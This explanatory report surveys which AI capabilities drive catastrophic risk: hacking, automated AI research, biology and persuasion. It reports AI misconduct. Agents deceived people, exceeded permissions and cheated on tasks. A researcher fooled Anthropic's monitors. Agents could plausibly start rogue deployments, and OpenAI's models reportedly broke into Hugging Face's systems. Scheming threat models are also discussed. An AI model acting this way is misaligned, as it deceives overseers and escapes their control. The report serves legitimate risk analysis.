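The index overstates how closely abilities are linked. Nearly everything about AI improved between 2023 and 2026 because developers spent more on computing and found better methods, so even two unrelated abilities would have risen together. Comparing models of the same age is a better test, and it shows clearer differences. When Epoch AI's analysts separated benchmark scores into independent patterns in 2025, the largest was general capability. The second largest distinguished models that were strong at agentic tasks but weaker at mathematics and vision, most clearly Anthropic's Claude models.

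Most of the benchmarks are also tests with right answers, in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. They can show that coding and mathematics tend to improve together, but they are little help in judging whether models that produce better pictures or livelier conversation are also better at hacking.

The jaggedness that Bengio and colleagues describe is also evidence against a single general ability. Karpathy's point about checkable rewards suggests that abilities will rise together mainly when a computer can score them. A computer can score both coding and finding security holes, by checking whether the repaired program passes its tests and whether the attack works.

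### What this does to the test

The test makes sense as a thought experiment even if no engineer could carry it out. We can ask how much the risk would fall if AI systems could do everything except hack, and use the answer to judge where a safeguard would help most. For example, a developer might block requests that look like attacks, or let only approved security firms use a model's full abilities. Either measure keeps most users from hacking with the model but leaves the ability in the model, so it protects better against a human attacker than against a model that escapes.

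If a developer can't build an AI that programs well without also making it good at hacking, the developer has to treat the two as one capability when deciding what to build. In the invented example, coding would then take on hacking's 60% share of catastrophic risk, although writing ordinary software hurts nobody. Because the share measures only catastrophic risk, it leaves out the useful work of coding agents, which the developer would lose by giving up both.

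The test can rank dangers only if the capabilities are narrow enough for a developer to include some and leave out others. Every ability in the example depends on understanding language, so language understanding would have a share close to 100%. So would anything else that all advanced models need, such as electricity.

Some visible capabilities are separable in this way. Anthropic became a leading developer of coding models without selling an image generator, so a model does not need to make pictures to write good software. Voice is also easy to leave out. Conversation is harder to separate, because the same model often chats with customers and repairs code for programmers. The public may therefore be looking at the model that matters for risk but seeing only its safest uses, in which case the difference between visible and dangerous capabilities is partly a difference in what people ask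 for.

### When a visible ability is a sign of a hidden one

If abilities rise together, people might be able to learn about the ones they can't see from the ones they can. A programmer who sees that a new model repairs software much better than the last one has good reason to suspect that it is also better at finding ways to break into it. This inference works because the two abilities are closely related and belong to the same model.

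The public often isn't using the best model. The mistakes of ChatGPT's outdated voice mode, for example, were no guide to what OpenAI's best model could do. Performance on a task also stops being a useful sign of progress once a system is near the top of the scale, as Cowen thought chatbots were on everyday questions.

Developers can also change how capable a model appears without changing its underlying ability to match. ChatGPT's success at counting letters in "strawberry" but not "cranberry" suggests that it had improved on a famous question much more than on counting. Conversely, a company might train a model to refuse or fail at dangerous tasks, and users would then see less ability than the model has.

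Where the link does hold, it is better at showing which of two models is more dangerous than by how much. The distances between scores on Epoch AI's index depend partly on the curve in its equation, and the index doesn't show at what score a model becomes able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have been about four months, or eight points, behind the best closed ones. That is a reason to expect a closed model's dangerous ability to reach downloadable models within months, but a model can match another's overall score and still be much worse at that ability.

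In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each limit. OpenAI suggested setting the limits using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word, or part of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI describes perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

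A single general measure makes sense only if dangerous abilities rise roughly in step with it, so the proposal assumes that they do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Missing those improvements is a serious gap, because o3 owed much of its advance to that kind of reasoning. A model could become much better at hacking in the same way without any change in its perplexity. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

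## Agentic coding and the automation of AI research

Agentic coding harms almost nobody directly. People worry about it because AI companies can use the same skill to speed up their own research. AI researchers do most of their work in software. To test an idea, a researcher writes code that changes the training data or method, trains a small model, and compares its scores with the old model's. An agent that can write, run and correct programs can take over much of this work. The company then builds a better model, which makes a better agent, which helps with the next round of research. If each round takes less time than the one before, dangerous abilities arrive sooner, and the people who build safeguards, write laws and repair vulnerable software have less time to prepare.

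The argument can fail at several points. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Agents might do all the engineering while people still set the pace by choosing the experiments. A new model might score better on coding tests without being a better researcher. A company might find improvements faster but then have to wait for chips. Agents might also speed up work on safeguards as much as everything else.

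Stix and colleagues describe two ways the loop could end in catastrophe. A company might unknowingly hand its research to a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The system could then gather computing power and access while helping to build its successors. Or the AI might work as intended, and its owner could gain so much power undetected that democratic institutions could no longer check it. Neither scenario has a precedent. The available evidence is about an earlier step, whether AI is speeding up AI research and by how much.

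### When the loop feeds itself

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for this loop in different ways. In an update that METR (2026) published in July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham noted that some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate by itself. The stronger meaning matters here because weak feedback is common. For example, engineers have long used computers to design better computers.

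In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability, progress slows down.

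Researchers often use r for the number that determines which of these outcomes occurs. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency doubles when a developer needs half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, the company buys no more chips, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. If r is 1, efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles, so research goes twice as fast. The next doubling of total effort takes twice as much work, so it takes the same time as the last one. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples, and the next doubling takes half the time. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by only 41%, and the next doubling takes 41% longer. In general, each doubling takes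 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | First doubling of total effort | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

This is why r above 1 means acceleration on fixed hardware. In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months, so the formula gives infinite efficiency after two years. That can't happen, and the company would run out of improvements or something else research needs long before then.

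A company that automated AI research would probably run short of chips, because testing ideas takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and the rest into experiments. If a company had ten times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips, most of them would spend their time waiting. Cleverer researchers might need fewer experiments to learn the same thing, but nobody knows how many fewer. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing. A 2026 paper that they also co-wrote describes their findings as inconclusive.

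New methods may also need larger training runs to be effective. By one estimate in the 2026 paper, algorithmic progress has multiplied training efficiency by about 2.5 a year in the largest training runs and by only 1.5 in small ones. A company that couldn't add chips might therefore gain less from its discoveries than past progress suggests. But developers have had more chips every year, so the difference may exist simply because they looked for methods that use them.

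### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. While people still do part of the research, however, better software raises research effort by less than the simple picture assumes. Their condition for a loop that sustains itself allows for this:

r × u × k > 1

u is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and k is the number of points a developer gains when software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They estimate k at 6.5 from the past relationship between computing power and scores. With r at 1, u must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

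They could only guess at the actual value of u. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Staff at Anthropic later said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, below the threshold. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself. At 9% each, they raise it by about half.

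Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which makes the loop look even weaker. But the result also depends heavily on r. They list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that software efficiency rises tenfold a year, which would put r at about 2 and the threshold at about 7% a point, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. If AI had only doubled researchers' output, the gain would be about 4% a point, below the threshold for either value of r. The calculation helps show which numbers matter, but it can't yet show whether AI companies are above the threshold.

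They also expect u to rise as models improve, and an average over 16 points could understate it for the latest ones. In their July note, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that none of the evidence for bottlenecks was overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Even a real acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one. If AI reduced that process's computing to zero, overall efficiency would double and then stop rising. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Manish Shetty think that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, is relatively hard for agents to improve because testing whether a change will work at scale is slow and expensive. Agents should do better at refining prompts and the software around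 a model, where a trial costs little.

Outsiders can't easily tell from the speed of progress whether AI self-improvement sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology, the average number of people each infected person infects. An AI developer's number is above 1 if the gains from one improvement grow from one generation of models to the next. In this model, a company's number could rise above 1 before anyone noticed progress speeding up, and progress could also be rapid for other reasons without the number exceeding 1.

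### Faster tasks and faster companies

AI can speed up research a great deal without a loop that sustains itself. Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which limits how much a whole job gains when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

f is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that part. Suppose AI takes over 26% of the work and does it almost instantly, so that s is very large. The other 74% takes as long as before, and the speed-up is 1 divided by 0.74, or about 1.35. To double the overall speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly. If it did that half only four times faster, the speed-up would be 1.6.

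The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. When the company announced the index in September 2026, it reported that Claude "leads" that share of its AI research and development, up from below 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work had reached AL5. Anthropic worked out the levels from internal records such as Slack messages.

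The index doesn't measure the share of working time that AI saves, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that AI makes Anthropic 1.35 times faster. That calculation assumes that AI does 26% of the work in no time and doesn't speed up the rest, but a person still spends time supervising the work Claude leads, and other work goes faster too. Anthropic put more than 90% of its research and development at the levels where AI either collaborates or leads. If all of that took up 90% of working time and went only twice as fast, the formula would give a speed-up of 1.8.

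The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same tasks, but they often start new ones when the work gets easier. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody at the company had spent four years on this, so the fixes were probably worth much less to Anthropic than four years of work it had chosen to do.

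### What agents do inside AI companies

Agents can work alone for much longer than they used to. METR measures this by a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Anthropic reports that time horizons rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure with its tasks.

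By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared code base, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Human review of the code has also become a new bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict.

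In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which is the figure Cunningham and colleagues used. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

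Claude performs best on tasks where a computer can score the result. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result doesn't imply that real training would become 52 times faster. Comparing the models with each other and with a person is more informative.

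Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored their answers by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which is a serious limitation because a discovery can speed up the next generation only if it works on large models.

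Choosing what to try next is harder to automate. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. They seem to be more useful for catching a researcher's mistakes than for replacing a researcher who is choosing well.

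There is less public evidence from other companies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents and similar tools had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it could not end above 100%. The figure shows how much of its research computing OpenAI was willing to devote to AI help, but gives little evidence of what the company gained.

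For a risk assessment described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how staff used them. It found that agents were doing significant engineering work. They completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when success was easy to check, as in optimising code or rewriting an existing program. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an opponent. Some apparent successes on long tasks were false because the agent had cheated.

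### METR's review of Anthropic

The best evidence on overall speed is METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and had access to staff interviews, training and computing data, and results from unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at close to twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

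METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. If 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, then AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

An increase to 1.7 falls short of the doubling that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets as its threshold for AI research, but the same calculation using the top of the confidence interval gives about 2.4, which would exceed it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried his statement in full.

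The review's benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR saw no evidence that anything would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review.

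Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but he did not want to give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

Employees in informal polls, who gave their answers with little effort, said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence. Even so, the gap between 12 and 1.9 is what one would expect if writing code is no longer what holds AI research back. An engineer who finishes a program in an afternoon instead of a week may still have to wait for a training run.

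In its review of the earlier risk report, METR also objected that Anthropic's reasoning missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. A company could be far from having a system that builds its own successor and still shorten everyone's time to prepare. If progress ran at 1.9 times the old pace, abilities that were three years away would arrive in about 19 months. At 1.3 times the old pace they would take about 28 months, and at three times, 12 months.

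### Can oversight speed up too?

Faster research raises risk only if safeguards fail to keep up. Some oversight of agents can grow with their number because it is automated. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took place. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person.

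Whether that is enough depends on how good the monitors are. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The researcher's private notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the monitors had read them. Current models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR thought they would find it very difficult to evade the monitors in the same way.

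Agents can also do safety research, as in the experiment on supervision. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, compared with about 12% for research carried out by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the company classified computing as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, so the true shares may be higher. Agents at Anthropic therefore seem to spend a larger share of their effort on safety than its researchers do.

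Agents are best at work a computer can score, and much safety work isn't like that. A program can check whether training runs faster, but it can't easily check whether a model is honest, especially if the model can detect what is being tested. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. Cheating on a speed test wastes some time, but an agent that cheats in safety research might convince its developer that a dangerous model is safe.

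### Hacking

Finding security holes, like repairing code, can be scored automatically. METR lists it with optimisation among the tasks where agents complete work that would take experts days or weeks. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its programme to help defenders, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in some of the world's most important software. As a result, the bottleneck in defence moved from finding holes to repairing them.

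The number comes from the company that makes the model, and a vulnerability rated severe is not always one an attacker could use in practice. OpenAI was also judging its own product when it concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. But it is hard to dismiss both companies' conclusions as advertising, because companies have reasons to avoid announcing that their products are dangerous, and these two rivals reached similar conclusions within months of each other.

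Defenders can also use AI to find software vulnerabilities, so the danger lies in the delay before they fix them. Another model of similar skill would probably find many of the same vulnerabilities, and some hospitals and power stations take years to patch old software. Downloadable models may match a closed model's abilities within months, so it matters a great deal who gets the strongest models first. Restricting early access to defenders is a reasonable way to use those months.

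Cyberattacks would have to become far worse than any so far to be catastrophic by themselves. NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in 2017, did more than $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, without advanced AI. That is well short of the hundreds of billions that OpenAI's framework counts as severe. The attack also came nowhere near ending political freedom or causing mass deaths. An attack on several countries' electricity supplies in winter could kill many people, but the attackers would have to do lasting damage as well as break in.

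Hacking matters more directly for loss of control, because an AI system would need it to get past its developer's security. METR's study of early 2026 assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI has since found that its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

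### Present dangers and forecasts

Hacking is the AI capability with the strongest case for driving catastrophic risk today. AI systems can already hack, and without that ability they would find it much harder to escape a developer's control. How much removing it would lower the risk depends on how likely an escape was in the first place, and METR's findings suggest that a serious one was unlikely in early 2026. The claim that human attackers could use AI hacking to cause mass deaths is still mainly a forecast, since nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

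Agentic coding contributes to catastrophic risk mainly through the other abilities it supports, and its direct effect is close to zero. Without it, AI systems would lose most of their ability to hack and to automate AI research, so its total effect on risk may be at least as large as that of either ability.

AI is already speeding up research at one leading company, probably by more than half, which brings forward whatever dangerous abilities the company would have reached anyway. Removing this speedup would delay those abilities, so research automation is already a driver of catastrophic risk, provided that people would use the extra time to reduce the risk. The claim that AI improving AI will soon become a self-sustaining loop is a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop was below the threshold for sustaining itself on their rough numbers, but other plausible numbers would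 put it above.

Forecasts about the automation of AI research have varied widely. In an August 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) 8%, that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips with better software, would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. These are different events, so the numbers can't be compared directly. But METR has since estimated that the pace of one company's progress had nearly doubled by October 2026, which makes the 2025 forecasts look rather low.

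An acceleration would probably not raise every danger at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in the near term for "narrow" abilities, whose results a computer can quickly check, than for abilities in general. This weakens Chris Painter's argument that a system able to improve itself could raise any of the dangers being tracked. Hacking is easy to check, so that danger would probably rise first. The danger from a model's advice on making a pathogen would probably rise more slowly, because the advice is much harder to check and a mistake may show up only after weeks in a laboratory.

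## Chat, images and video as sources of catastrophic risk

A terrorist who wanted laboratory advice from AI would probably ask a chatbot, the form of AI most people know. Visible capabilities therefore need the same scrutiny as coding and hacking.

### Help with biological weapons

Someone who wants to start a pandemic needs a dangerous pathogen, and making one takes laboratory skill. Many scientists have that skill, but almost none of them want to kill people. AI could raise the risk by helping some of the people who do want to kill acquire the skill.

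The best test of this is a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the methods. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

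The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it.

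Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced novices' chances of success or more than doubled them.

Under the counterfactual test, if a novice's chance of making a pathogen rises in the same proportion as this estimate, AI accounts for 0.42/1.42 of that chance, or about 30%. At the ends of the interval, the share would be −35%, meaning that novices would do better without AI, and 62%. These shares cover only the danger from novices, and the trial measured only laboratory work. It left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and all the participants had agreed to try. Outside the trial, AI might also persuade more people to start or keep them from giving up. Participants with AI were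 more likely to reach 21 of the 22 tracked steps, although they were no more likely to finish.

The trial was also too small, because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

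### Were the obstacles hands or bad advice?

How far the trial's result applies to newer models depends on why AI helped so little. One explanation is that the tasks required tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people acquire by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. A better chatbot might not help much with tacit knowledge.

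The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, and the think tank RAND read the participants' conversations. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models were frequently wrong, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues saw the same in the DNA task, where models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Newer models could remove this obstacle even if users' manual skills did not improve.

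AI already helps novices far more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment on eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that hands-on work is a real barrier, but the two experiments used different tasks, so comparing them can't establish how large the barrier is.

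The models in the trial are now old. Most participants used systems such as o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records that a later OpenAI model scored higher than every human expert on each of the report's tests of biological knowledge. No published laboratory trial has yet used a 2026 model, so the best evidence about these models comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks.

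### What developers say about newer models

OpenAI first applied its High level in biology to ChatGPT agent, which it launched in July 2025 while the trial was still running. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes this as a precaution and says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The trial's results, published seven months later, are consistent with that caution because they neither showed a large effect nor ruled one out.

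Developers' judgements have since become firmer. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to make new ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as past CB-1 and judged that it had not passed CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reached the same verdict on both thresholds "with some uncertainty".

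Outsiders have little evidence to check this against. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the September judgement, found no new automated test for CB-2 since May. It recommended that Anthropic develop more tests with third parties, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

Other developers have produced weaker evidence for the opposite view. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. Some had help from Reflection's model, Beam, and others from an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped the novices. It also said that the result was not statistically significant and that one outlier strongly influenced it, so the trial is poor evidence that the help is small.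 Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

Trained scientists may be more likely to benefit than novices, because they can recognise a wrong answer and have the practical skills that the novices lacked. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited help to people without the necessary ability, but was unsure how much it might speed up people who already had expertise. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Such work often has ordinary medical uses too, so this doesn't establish what the scientists intended.

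Biological knowledge is probably a driver of catastrophic risk, though the evidence is weaker than for hacking. AI systems have broken into real computers, but nobody has shown that they give a would-be attacker decisive help in a laboratory. Biology could lead to mass death more directly than hacking, however, because a pathogen that spreads well keeps spreading without further action by the attacker. Even a modest increase in the number of people who could make one would therefore matter.

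### Winning arguments

Persuasion is another visible chatbot capability, and it could lead to catastrophe mainly through politics. A government or company might use AI to win over enough people to take power, and then keep it permanently. An AI system might also persuade the people who oversee it to trust it too much.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI persuades people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the table gives the change in participants' ratings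 beyond the change in the control group's.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models from four developers | About 13 |

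To give the debaters an advantage, the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for time to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which were false.

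In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

### From an argument to a seizure of power

These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

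If a party persuaded one voter in ten to spend 14 minutes with such an AI, the shift in average opinion across the electorate would be about 1.3 points that day and about 0.2 points some months later. These estimates are optimistic, because the researchers paid their participants and most voters would close the chat. Opponents could also use AI.

Taking power permanently requires officials, police and soldiers who will carry out orders, not just a change in opinion. Persuasion is one way to get their cooperation, but it would be less necessary if AI agents could do their jobs. The danger would then come more from capabilities that fewer people see.

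The study does not rule out two ways that chatbots could contribute to catastrophic risk. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every side has the best AI, power may go to the companies that build it, since they decide which positions their models will argue for. Hundreds of millions of people also consult chatbots every week, and nobody has measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up over years. An assistant that most of a country trusted, controlled by one company or government, could matter much more than a campaign of short chats.

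An AI trying to persuade its overseers to approve something does not need the effect to last, because the approval might take only an afternoon. But overseers are harder to persuade than members of the public. They can check the AI's claims against logs and tests, and in the study the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the topic.

Developers' tests have not settled how dangerous this is. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and its score fell in the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between strong models.

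Persuasion probably adds something to the risk of a lasting loss of political freedom, and it could help an AI system escape control. But its measured effects are too short-lived to rank it with hacking as a source of catastrophic risk. The evidence comes from single conversations between strangers, so a study showing that the effects accumulate would change this judgement.

### Fake pictures, voices and videos

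Fake media already does serious harm. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, counted 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Some of this material uses the faces of real children. Bengio and colleagues report that fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery made with AI are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common they are.

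Political fakes are common too, but their effects are harder to find. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that used an imitation of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. Biden won it anyway. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording appeared in which an opposition leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second, but nobody has shown that the recording changed the result. Video may also add less to persuasion than people assume. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text.

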